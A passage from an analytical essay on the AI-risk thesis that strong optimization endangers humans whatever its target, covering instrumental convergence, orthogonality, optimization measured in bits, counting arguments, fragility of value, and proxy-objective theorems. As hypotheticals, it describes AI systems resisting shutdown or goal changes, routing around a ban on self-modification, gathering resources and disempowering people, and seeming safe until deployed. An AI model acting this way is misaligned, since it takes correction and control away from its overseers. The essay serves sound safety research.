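# The thesis that strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target

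## What the thesis claims

In AI risk research, target-independent danger is the claim that a process powerful enough at steering the world towards an outcome endangers humans almost regardless of what that outcome is. On this view, a machine whose only purpose is to calculate digits of pi would threaten people for much the same reasons as one whose purpose is to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on AI risk, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the claim in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a widely cited form in 2012. The claim is distinct from the fears that somebody will misuse AI or that a machine will come to hate its makers.

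### The basic terms

An optimization process is anything, whether or not it is a mind, that reliably moves a system towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. A growing tree is an example. Flint points out in *The ground of optimization* that if a few branches are cut off, the tree's final shape will probably change, but it will still grow towards its full size. A billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimization process, because nudging a single ball will probably make them all come to rest somewhere else.

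The target is the set of outcomes, or the ordering of outcomes, that an optimization process pushes towards. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport, which is the target.

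An agent is an optimization process that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them. The friend at the wheel is an agent, because she looks for another route when a road is closed, but the tree is not. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For a passenger flying home to see her sister, the visit is a final goal and the boarding pass is an instrumental one. Some means are useful to almost everybody. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing tax returns, which prevents trouble that would interfere with many other things a person might want. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals.

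An expected-utility maximizer scores outcomes on one fixed numerical scale and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Suppose a walker rates a dry walk with empty hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker takes it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it is worth 9, so the walker leaves it. No real agent does this sum for everything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that exact maximization is computationally intractable and instead describes a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, far towards the other end, a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

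### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned readers that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". He explained why in a chapter drafted in 2006 for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People who hear the word "mind" assume human traits without noticing that they do so. He described human minds as a tiny dot in the space of all possible minds, which itself lies within the larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is an optimization process but not a mind. It produces complex working machinery without thought or feeling, and biologists before the 1960s who expected it to produce kindly results were wrong.

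The neutral wording therefore avoids any assumption of consciousness, malice or human motives. It also sidesteps the common objection that an AI is mechanical and so "not really intelligent". In a blog post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines someone insisting on this, and points out that being right about the word would not protect anyone if the machine's outputs wiped out humanity.

A term broad enough to cover trees also covers many things that endanger nobody, and Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, accepts that only some optimization is dangerous. The thesis therefore relies on the word "strong" to pick out the dangerous cases. Yudkowsky measures strength in bits, by how improbable an equally good result would be in a random draw, but strength alone does not settle what a system will do. In the 2006 draft, he criticizes arguments that conclude a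 powerful AI would destroy humanity just because it could. He calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but to predict that it will, one must show that it has a motive as well as the ability.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, argued that goal-seeking systems of any design, whatever their target, will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. On his account, even a chess robot would resist being unplugged. Bostrom adopted the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. He wrote of instrumental reasons instead, and he also proposed a separate thesis about which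 goals an intelligent system can have.

### Three strengths of the claim

Writers on the subject slide between versions of the thesis that differ a good deal in what they commit their holders to.

- *For every target*: whatever a strong enough optimization process pushes towards, it endangers humans.
- *For most targets under some measure*: given some way of saying how large each part of the set of possible targets is, the dangerous targets make up nearly all of it.
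- *For most targets, provided the system also has certain other properties*: the same claim, restricted to systems that can, for example, act on things outside the problem that people gave them.

The version of the thesis that covers every target is false as it stands. A system whose whole target is to switch itself off harmlessly will press its off-button and stop, if it has access to the button. Stronger optimization makes it better at stopping without harm.

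The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson turn this exception into a design proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). Developers would make being shut down the AI's only final goal, then put the shutdown button out of its reach, for instance in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI would work for humans in exchange for access to the button. If it ever learned to hack, it would use the skill to open the safe and turn itself off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses when such a goal would be a good idea.

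The counterexample depends on the word "harmlessly", as Goldstein and Robinson's own footnotes show. An AI that only wants to be off might disable humanity first, in case people interfere with its one attempt, though Goldstein and Robinson think simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable. If training goes slightly wrong, the AI might want to shut down as many times as possible, which gives it a reason to keep coming back. If it regards every copy of itself as itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure that no copy survives. The exception is real but narrow, because a small change in the target can undo it.

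Other exceptions include the goal of doing nothing, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) mention in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists. The founders of the argument mostly avoided claims about every target. Omohundro did say "I don't care what the goal is" in his *AGI-08 Talk* at a 2008 conference, but when he discussed resources he said "almost all goals". Bostrom writes of "a wide range" of goals. Yudkowsky advised against general claims about all possible minds, and in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* he holds that for almost any consistent property, some possible mind has it.

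The counterexample does not refute the version about most targets under some measure, but that version needs a measure that is specified and justified. There are infinitely many possible targets, so "most" has no meaning until somebody says how to weigh them. Even a natural weighting of all possible targets may not tell us much about the targets that real machines will have. Bales and colleagues report a similar objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain the goals of future systems, so a result about goals in general may be true but irrelevant. They think both sides should respond by looking harder at the goals that developers are likely to produce. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the version that includes other properties, because it at least directs attention to actual systems.

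### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's other claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which pairings are possible, and does not imply that they are all equally likely or that engineers could easily give a system whichever goal they liked.

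Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose argument Bales and colleagues summarize, accept the thesis only for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. They think that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such a machine would seek ethical coherence and might well drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that reflection can fail to improve an agent's goals, not how often it would.

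Target-independent danger is a separate claim from the orthogonality thesis, which concerns the goals a capable system can have. It concerns what happens once the system has a goal. A person can consistently accept either claim and deny the other, but the usual argument for catastrophe depends on both. If instrumental convergence holds but every sufficiently intelligent system comes to care about human welfare, such systems would still gather resources, but they would use them for our benefit. If instead a superintelligence can have any goal at all, but no common set of means serves most goals, a machine devoted to the digits of pi might just calculate on the computer it already has and pose no danger.

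Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence might care only about calculating digits of pi, and that in many situations it would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that yielded more digits, but it would stop once it expected a world without people to yield more.

### The argument in steps

Grace summarizes the usual case for catastrophe in three steps: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will take control of the future. The second step contains most of the reasoning for why strong optimization would be dangerous whatever its target, and that reasoning is easier to examine in smaller parts.

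1. A strong optimization process pursues one target consistently, across many actions and situations.
2. Its strength leaves the target open, since almost any target can go with almost any level of ability (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Outcomes in which humans survive and live well make up a tiny part of all possible outcomes, so most targets do not call for them.
4. Where a target leaves out something that humans need, strong optimization pushes that thing to whatever level serves the target, often an extreme one. *World access enters here*: the system must have channels through which it can observe and affect things outside its assigned problem.
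5. The same means help with most targets, among them staying in operation, keeping the target unchanged and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
6. A strong enough system recognizes that its own operation and its own target are among these means, and protects them. *A self-model enters here*: the system must represent itself as a physical thing that somebody could stop, change or copy.
7. The system also finds ways to gain resources and new abilities, and uses them. *An open-ended action space enters here*: its available actions must include some that nobody listed in advance, and among these must be ways of gaining further actions.
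8. Humans need many of the same resources, and humans might interfere, so the system's pursuit of its target harms or disempowers them.
9. Strong enough optimization therefore endangers humans for most targets.

The list describes two ways that harm can occur. In steps 3 and 4, people are harmed by a side effect, without any contest over anything. In steps 5 to 8, the harm comes from gathering resources and removing obstacles. An objection can rule out one of these without ruling out the other.

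The three assumptions are easy to miss because the standard presentations place them in definitions and examples. Omohundro's talk defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", so it assumes access to the world before the argument begins. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to this assumption. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so more computing power gives the program no reason to look beyond the board. For such a program, the argument stops at step 4, however well it plays.

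Omohundro argues that a system that can rewrite itself will want a detailed model of itself first, because it might otherwise damage its goals by accident. This presupposes that the system can rewrite itself and considers doing so. To engineers who would simply forbid self-modification, he replies that a truly intelligent machine will treat the barrier as another problem to solve and perhaps build a proxy to make the changes for it. This reply assumes an open-ended action space, and it is plausible for a machine that can build proxies.

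Step 1 is also a condition, though a more visible one. Grace describes a household robot that runs on a vast number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy for years without searching for new ways to do so or becoming more consistent in pursuing tidiness. Given these conditions, the nine steps can support only the claim that strong optimization is dangerous for most targets when the system also has certain other properties.

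Bales and colleagues raise two further questions that a full case for catastrophe must answer: whether an AI that sought power would get it, and why people would deploy such a system. The thesis assumes that the AI would get power, since it covers only optimization that is "strong enough". It doesn't cover the second question, for which Bales and colleagues point to commercial and military competition, and to the chance that a system might appear safe during development and turn dangerous only after release.

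## Small targets in a vast space of outcomes

The claim that outcomes good for humans make up a tiny part of all possible outcomes requires a way to measure the size of that part. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization strength in bits, from his blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), provides one.

### Bits of optimization

The measure requires an ordering of outcomes from worst to best by the standard the process pushes towards. It also requires an outcome space, which is the set of all outcomes being compared, along with a way to measure the size of each part of the set. For a finite set, the simplest way is to count each outcome once.

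Take the outcome that the process reached and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. Then compare the size of that group with the size of the whole space:

bits of optimization = log₂ (size of the whole space ÷ size of the part that ranks at least as high as the outcome reached)

Suppose a control panel has ten on/off switches, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, all weighted equally. A system that finds the best setting scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits, and one that finds the second-best scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 2) = 9 bits. A system that ends up at the worst setting scores 0, because all 1,024 settings are at least as good. Each extra bit halves the target, which is the set of settings at least as good as the one the system reaches.

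Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the fractions quickly become tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also allow scores to be added together, so finding the best setting on each of two separate panels scores 20 bits.

We can read the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if no optimization were going on. But we could give anything a high score by choosing the preference ordering afterwards. If you flip a coin 30 times, for example, the string you get is one of about a billion, so the coin scores 30 bits under an ordering that ranks that string above all others. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a supposed preference help with prediction. A statement of a system's preferences and power should shorten the full description of what happens.

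### How the outcome space changes the score

Suppose each of the ten switches also has a third position, which nobody would ever want. There are now 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings, and finding the same best one scores almost 16 bits. Or suppose the last person to leave the room sets the panel correctly half the time. If we weight each setting by how likely it is to occur without the system, finding the best one scores 1 bit. The score changes even though the system does the same thing in every case. Adding any number of switches that don't affect the ordering leaves the score at 10 bits, because the total number of settings and the number of equally good best ones grow by the same factor.

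*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed definitions, weights outcomes by a default distribution, which is how likely they would be expected to be if the agent did nothing. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway. Unlike simply counting outcomes, this works even when there are infinitely many.

A commenter on the review imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. By Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first shows vastly more optimization, although both are equally easy to press. A default distribution can take circumstances into account, such as tacos being less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, but the commenter thinks that finding the right default is more or less the entire problem.

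Readers of Yudkowsky's original post complained that the figure depends mostly on the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts a process made. A program that tries all 1,024 settings and one that works out the answer immediately both score 10 bits. In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate matter. That seems reasonable when assessing danger, because an outcome does the same harm whether it was easy or hard to find.

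A more important limitation is that bits don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The review scores an action by averaging the scores of its possible results, which gives odd answers when chance is involved. With eight equally weighted outcomes, a system that reliably reaches the fourth-best scores 1 bit. A system that gets the best half the time and the worst half the time scores 3 bits or 0, so it averages 1.5. The second system scores higher even if the top four outcomes are all excellent and the bottom one is a disaster.

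Numerical scales of value, like temperature scales, have no natural zero or unit, so replacing the ordering with one creates a new problem: a good measure should not depend on which version of the scale someone picks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries counting value upwards from the worst outcome, but then adding a worse outcome that has no chance of happening changes the score. The review also considers a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected value is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the length, in bits, of a certain description. But an action's extra bits are then just its extra units of value, so multiplying the scale by ten gives ten times the bits for the same preferences.

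*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post from a research camp on AI safety, goes further and questions whether rankings alone are much use. Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another usually gets the second-best but sometimes falls to the fourth. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which agent is the stronger optimizer. Even without chance, the answer depends on when we compare them, since one system may peak early and collapse while another improves slowly. Requiring that things never get worse along the way would exclude any agent that accepts a setback now for a larger gain later. The post suggests converting ranks into bits and adding them up over time, but notes that this turns the problem into ordinary maximization of a numerical reward.

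Bits still work as a measure for a well-defined problem like the panel. Yudkowsky never expected anyone to calculate an exact figure for most real problems, and he offered the idea as a standard to guide thinking. But nobody can say how many bits make optimization strong enough to be dangerous.

### Equal scores, unequal danger

Suppose a logic puzzle has twenty cells, each black or white, and only one correct solution. It can be filled in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so a program that solves it scores 20 bits. Now suppose another program controls twenty circuit breakers on a power grid, each open or closed, and ranks the combinations by how many homes lose power. Only one combination blacks out the whole region, and if the program finds it, it also scores 20 bits.

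The less important of two outcomes can even get the higher score. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting the switch scores 1 bit, while solving a Rubik's cube scores about 65 bits because the cube has about 43 quintillion positions.

These cases differ in what the variables stand for in the physical world, which the formula leaves out. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimization, the ability to hit small targets in many different kinds of problem without wasting resources, rather than as a raw number of bits in some arbitrary domain. This is closer to what people fear, but a system with that ability still needs some connection to the power grid to affect it.

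### The counting argument

The same way of measuring leads to an argument about human survival.

1. Human life depends on many conditions, such as breathable air, drinkable water, food and a temperature within a fairly narrow band.
2. Humans survive only if all of these conditions hold at once, so few of all the possible outcomes have living humans in them.
3. A target that somebody chose without regard to humans picks out outcomes by some other feature, which has no particular connection with these conditions.
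4. Outcomes with living humans are therefore about as rare within the target as they are in the whole space, and a process that hits the target will almost certainly land on an outcome without them.

Suppose human survival requires 50 conditions, each of which holds in half of all outcomes, independently of the others. All 50 hold in (1/2)⁵⁰ of outcomes, or about one in 10¹⁵. By Yudkowsky's measure, keeping humans alive then takes 50 bits of optimization, and a process that is optimizing for something else will meet all the conditions only by luck.

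Nearly all of the conclusion's force comes from the assumption that each condition holds in half of all outcomes. If each holds in 90% of outcomes, about one outcome in 200 meets all 50. If each holds in 99%, about 60% of outcomes do. The number of conditions also depends partly on how we divide them. We can count breathable air as one condition, or we can count oxygen, pressure and the absence of various poisons separately. If there are ten broad conditions and each holds in half of all outcomes, one outcome in 1,024 meets them all.

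There may be no neutral way to define "most" targets. The 19th-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius as the chord's midpoint, and 1/4 if you pick the midpoint at random within the circle. "Random", like "most", has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the selection procedure. Versions of the argument that count plans instead of targets have the same problem.

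A defender can plausibly reply that the exact fraction hardly matters, because it will be small under almost any measure not designed around humans. By volume, for example, nearly all of the universe would kill an unprotected person within minutes. So the second step probably still holds in a rough form, without the figure of one in 10¹⁵.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. Breathable air, food and a stable climate all depend heavily on plants and sunlight, so if one is present, the others probably are too. If all 50 conditions depended only on five independent facts, each with even odds, one outcome in 32 would meet them all. Because the conditions are connected, a process that killed most plants would also violate many of them at once.

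A more basic problem is that the present world, which meets all 50 conditions, is also a one-in-10¹⁵ outcome by this count, yet it exists. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments of this kind with one common among creationists, who count the possible proteins or DNA sequences, point out that only a minute fraction function, and conclude that random chance could not have found the ones that do. The arithmetic may well be right, but evolution built on what already worked rather than drawing each protein at random from the full set.

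Next year's world likewise starts from this year's. Under the default distribution, if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the next year without interference from a powerful optimizer, its survival takes about 0.01 bits of optimization, not 50. But the comparison with creationism doesn't fully answer the worry, because natural selection tends to preserve whatever helps an organism work, while a process with an unrelated target has no similar tendency to preserve what humans need. Human bodies also evolved for roughly the conditions we have now, so a large change in almost any direction is more likely to hurt us than to help us. Whether a strong optimizer would make changes that large is an open question.

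Counting possible outcomes doesn't show whether hitting a target would endanger humans, because the count assumes that every variable in the world is redrawn at random. Suppose the world consists of 1,000 variables, and human survival depends on 50 of them, all of which currently have the right values. A target specifies values for 10 variables, picked at random, and leaves the other 990 unspecified. The chance that none of the 10 is among the 50 is about 60%. If the process changes only the 10 variables in its target, humans will probably be fine, even though the target was chosen without regard for them.

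Counting possible targets shows only that most of them contain no built-in reason to keep the world habitable. The argument therefore depends on its next step, which is that a strong optimizer pushes variables outside its target beyond what people can tolerate.

### Survival and value

The 50 conditions are requirements for staying alive. Many writers on the subject also worry that the future might contain nothing worthwhile. Human extinction and a worthless future could each happen without the other, since people might survive for millions of years in a bleak world, and a world without humans might be full of other beings leading wonderful lives.

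In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in reliable detail will "contain almost nothing of worth". The counting argument covers targets that ignore humans altogether, but the fragility thesis also applies to targets that come close to what humans want and leave out one thing.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values except our dislike of repetition might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy most but not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made a great discovery without discovering anything. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such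 omission would ruin the future on its own, but not that every one would.

Some readers object that this is parochial, since a galaxy of strange creatures might find great value in goals that mean nothing to us, and that need not be a bad future. Yudkowsky answers that he would be delighted with such a galaxy, but that wanting variety and surprise is itself a human value, and he sees no reason to expect it in a machine that lacks our other values. Even curiosity need not last, because most maximizers would explore only as long as it helped them reach their goal, then repeat the best option they had found.

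In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill offer a simple model of why one flaw might matter so much. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so every added factor halves the expected product. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives then scores 0.034, and even one better than 999 out of 1,000 scores only about 0.48.

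This is close to the arithmetic of the 50 conditions and has a similar weakness, because the result depends mostly on multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the five factors, a future that scored full marks on four and zero on the fifth would have 80% of the maximum value, whereas with multiplication it has none. Moorhouse and MacAskill also defend the general conclusion on other grounds. They argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning they count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best we could achieve.

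On a fussy view, a future that most people would love to live in can score low. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with very little suffering among animals. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal civilization spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Nobody in that civilization is in danger, so the fragility thesis could be true without strong optimization posing any threat to human life.

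### How extreme the optimization must be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates the thesis as the claim that the best available long-term outcome according to a slightly wrong scale of value is likely to be roughly worthless according to the right one. He has also claimed more generally that if any two agents' values differ slightly, even after each has reflected on them, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will be worth little to the other. An AI with values slightly different from ours might therefore find a future run by humans as worthless as we would find one run by the AI.

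Carlsmith sketches an argument for the thesis that draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Two similar scales of value mostly agree about ordinary options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger set of options, and somewhere in that set they stop agreeing. An option's score on the wrong scale then no longer predicts its score on the right one. We should therefore expect the option that scores highest on the wrong scale to be about as good as one drawn at random, and so worthless if random arrangements of matter are worthless.

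The last step again relies on the random draw, which raises the question of how to weight the options. It also assumes that the agreement disappears completely, when it might only weaken. Carlsmith says he has not yet seen the theoretical case worked out rigorously. He adds that the same reasoning seems to apply between people, or even to one person at different ages, which would make your ideal future nearly worthless to your neighbor. One can accept that conclusion or take it as evidence against the argument, though AIs may well differ from us much more than our neighbors do.

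Carlsmith also lists exceptions. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could be content with many different futures, as long as they contained little suffering. An agent that cares at least a little about how things go by other agents' standards would leave something for them, although he thinks this kind of niceness may itself be a narrow target.

Optimization for paperclips apparently doesn't have to be extreme to be dangerous, because paperclips are so far from what people value. Even a half-hearted pursuit of paperclips produces very little that people care about, just as a half-hearted pursuit of human values produces few paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has slightly odd concepts of both. In everyday situations it would behave much like an AI with the normal concepts, and only a wide and intense search would find the cases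 where the two diverge. He concludes that some degree of extremity matters when values are close, and that nobody has yet worked out how much.

Carlsmith compares this with the difference between recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph and producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat will usually do for the first task, but its errors can affect the second much more. Something similar may hold for motives. If an AI uses honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest plans and then choosing among the rest on other grounds, a small error in its concept of honesty may do little damage. An AI that tries to bring about the most honest possible future would be much more sensitive to the same error. Carlsmith has not seen an argument that small errors in such filters would usually lead to catastrophe, and he thinks this question matters more for AI safety than the fragility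 of value.

Yudkowsky has also moved away from near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, does not rely heavily on the old thesis, because current methods are too crude to produce an AI that shares all our values but one. He expects parts of an AI's goals to look about right in training, but the outcomes that best satisfy them to be very different from anything its developers had in mind.

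## Why neglected variables are pushed to extremes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a reason to expect that a strong optimizer will interfere with things outside its target. A process that left those things alone would do people little harm, even if its target did not include them. Russell was responding to *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge in November 2014, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the mythology around AI does more damage than the algorithms. Edge invited other scientists to comment, and Russell gave his reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014).

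Suppose a system optimizes a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. Russell says that the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be very bad for people if they care about one of those variables. He compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

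### Widgets and clean air

Optimization often, but not always, pushes the variables an objective omits to extremes. Suppose a factory has 100 units of energy, each of which can either make one widget or keep one unit of air clean, and the objective counts only widgets. Moving a unit of energy from air to widgets always raises the score, so the best plan makes 100 widgets and leaves no clean air. This happens because cleaning air uses energy that could make widgets, even though the objective doesn't penalize clean air. A variable that didn't compete with widgets for energy need not end at an extreme.

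The table shows how the best plan changes with the set-up, where w is the number of widgets and a is the amount of clean air.

| Change to the example | Objective | Widgets | Clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | w | 100 | 0 |
| Air has a small weight | w + 0.01a | 100 | 0 |
| Widgets have diminishing returns | √w | 100 | 0 |
| Small weight, diminishing returns on both | √w + 0.01√a | 99.99 | 0.01 |
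| Larger weight, diminishing returns on both | √w + 0.5√a | 80 | 20 |
| Air needs none of the energy | w | 100 | unchanged |

A small weight on air makes no difference by itself, because each unit of energy still adds 1 to the score as a widget and only 0.01 as clean air. Diminishing returns on widgets don't help by themselves either, because the hundredth widget adds less than the first but still more than air, which adds nothing. If air has a small weight and both widgets and air have diminishing returns, some air remains, but only a hundredth of a unit. If people need 20 units to breathe, they still die, and the weight on air has to reach 0.5 before they survive. An objective therefore has to give everything that matters roughly enough weight, not just include it.

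More resources can make the outcome better. Suppose a factory maximizes √w + 0.01a, where w is the number of widgets and a is the number of units of air, and each widget or unit of air takes one unit of energy. With 100 units of energy, the factory uses all of them on widgets. With 10,000, it makes 2,500 widgets and uses the other 7,500 units on air, because another widget would add less to the objective than another unit of air.

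In the last row, widgets and air share no resource, and the extreme result disappears even though the objective ignores air. The system has no reason to damage or protect the air. If the cheapest way to make widgets also produces smoke, the two are connected again. A connection can also help people. If the factory needs human workers, who need to breathe, even an objective that counts only widgets gives the system a reason to keep some air clean for as long as it needs the workers.

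### When leaving something out is certain to be costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model the problem in general terms. They describe the world by L numerical attributes, each measuring something a human cares about. The human's utility increases with each attribute. A constraint limits which states are possible, and every attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so at the limit, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

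A robot receives a proxy, an objective that stands in for the human's real preferences. The proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the others. The robot changes the world gradually, never breaks the constraint, and in the long run pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor, which extends the widget result to any number of attributes. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

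Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute can reach its minimum without making anyone worse off. For example, a person who values a widget and a unit of clean air equally, however much of each there is, gets a total of 100 from any split of the energy. Proving a loss also requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

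Their second theorem is that this condition holds if and only if omitting an attribute from the proxy can lower utility without limit. For any level of utility, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimizing the proxy will bring utility down to that level or below, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The condition fails for the person who values widgets and air equally, because if air could fall to −900, a world with 1,000 widgets would still give them a utility of 100.

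Diminishing returns for the human are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Suppose utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the amount of the constraint used up per unit of increase never becomes negligible. Then the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero.

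Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximize revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility can rise to 20 as all four attributes reach 5, but the system continues past that point. If nothing can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designers end up worse off than when they started, but not catastrophically, because the floor is at zero.

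The theorem depends mainly on the shared constraint, which assumes that more of any attribute always uses up something the others could have had. This rules out cases like the one where workers need clean air. The loss also depends on attributes being able to fall very low, and on the robot continuing as long as it can raise the proxy at all. Clean air can fall far enough to kill everyone, so it is realistic to assume that attributes can fall very low. It is much less clear that everything people value competes for the same limited resources, although energy, land and raw materials go into many things.

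### The remedies in the same model

One remedy is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the human's utility function with those values filled in, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is hard in practice because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the human can guarantee only zero gain, by switching the robot off immediately, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny improvement in something it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces one attribute only to increase another. The human can then build a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. For small enough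 changes, a gain in this proxy is also a gain in utility, and the human updates the proxy before the changes become too large.

In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so the original proxy is the right one to begin with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the human should stop. If the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot keeps everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

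These proofs require a robot that works slowly compared with the time people take to react, and a human who knows which attributes matter most at each point. The robot must also not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy. This last requirement is strong, since Omohundro argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to resist such changes.

### Modest and precise targets

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, says Russell's claim is less obvious than it sounds. It is plausible when a system maximizes something, because the maximum probably lies far outside normal conditions. A system that only has to bring its variables to ordinary values might not need to disturb anything else.

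Armstrong describes an AI that can produce 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones and 30 by inventing new ones. It could also dominate the world's widget industry and produce 10,000, or take over the world and produce 10⁶⁰. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will prefer to take over the world. One that wants exactly 10,000 still benefits from a great deal of control, but one that wants 15 could apparently just use the efficient methods.

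He argues that even this target can be dangerous if the world is uncertain. Suppose the AI's score is −(w − 15)², so that it loses points for making too many widgets or too few. Machines break down and deliveries arrive late, so the AI can't fix w exactly and maximizes its expected score instead:

expected score = −(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)²

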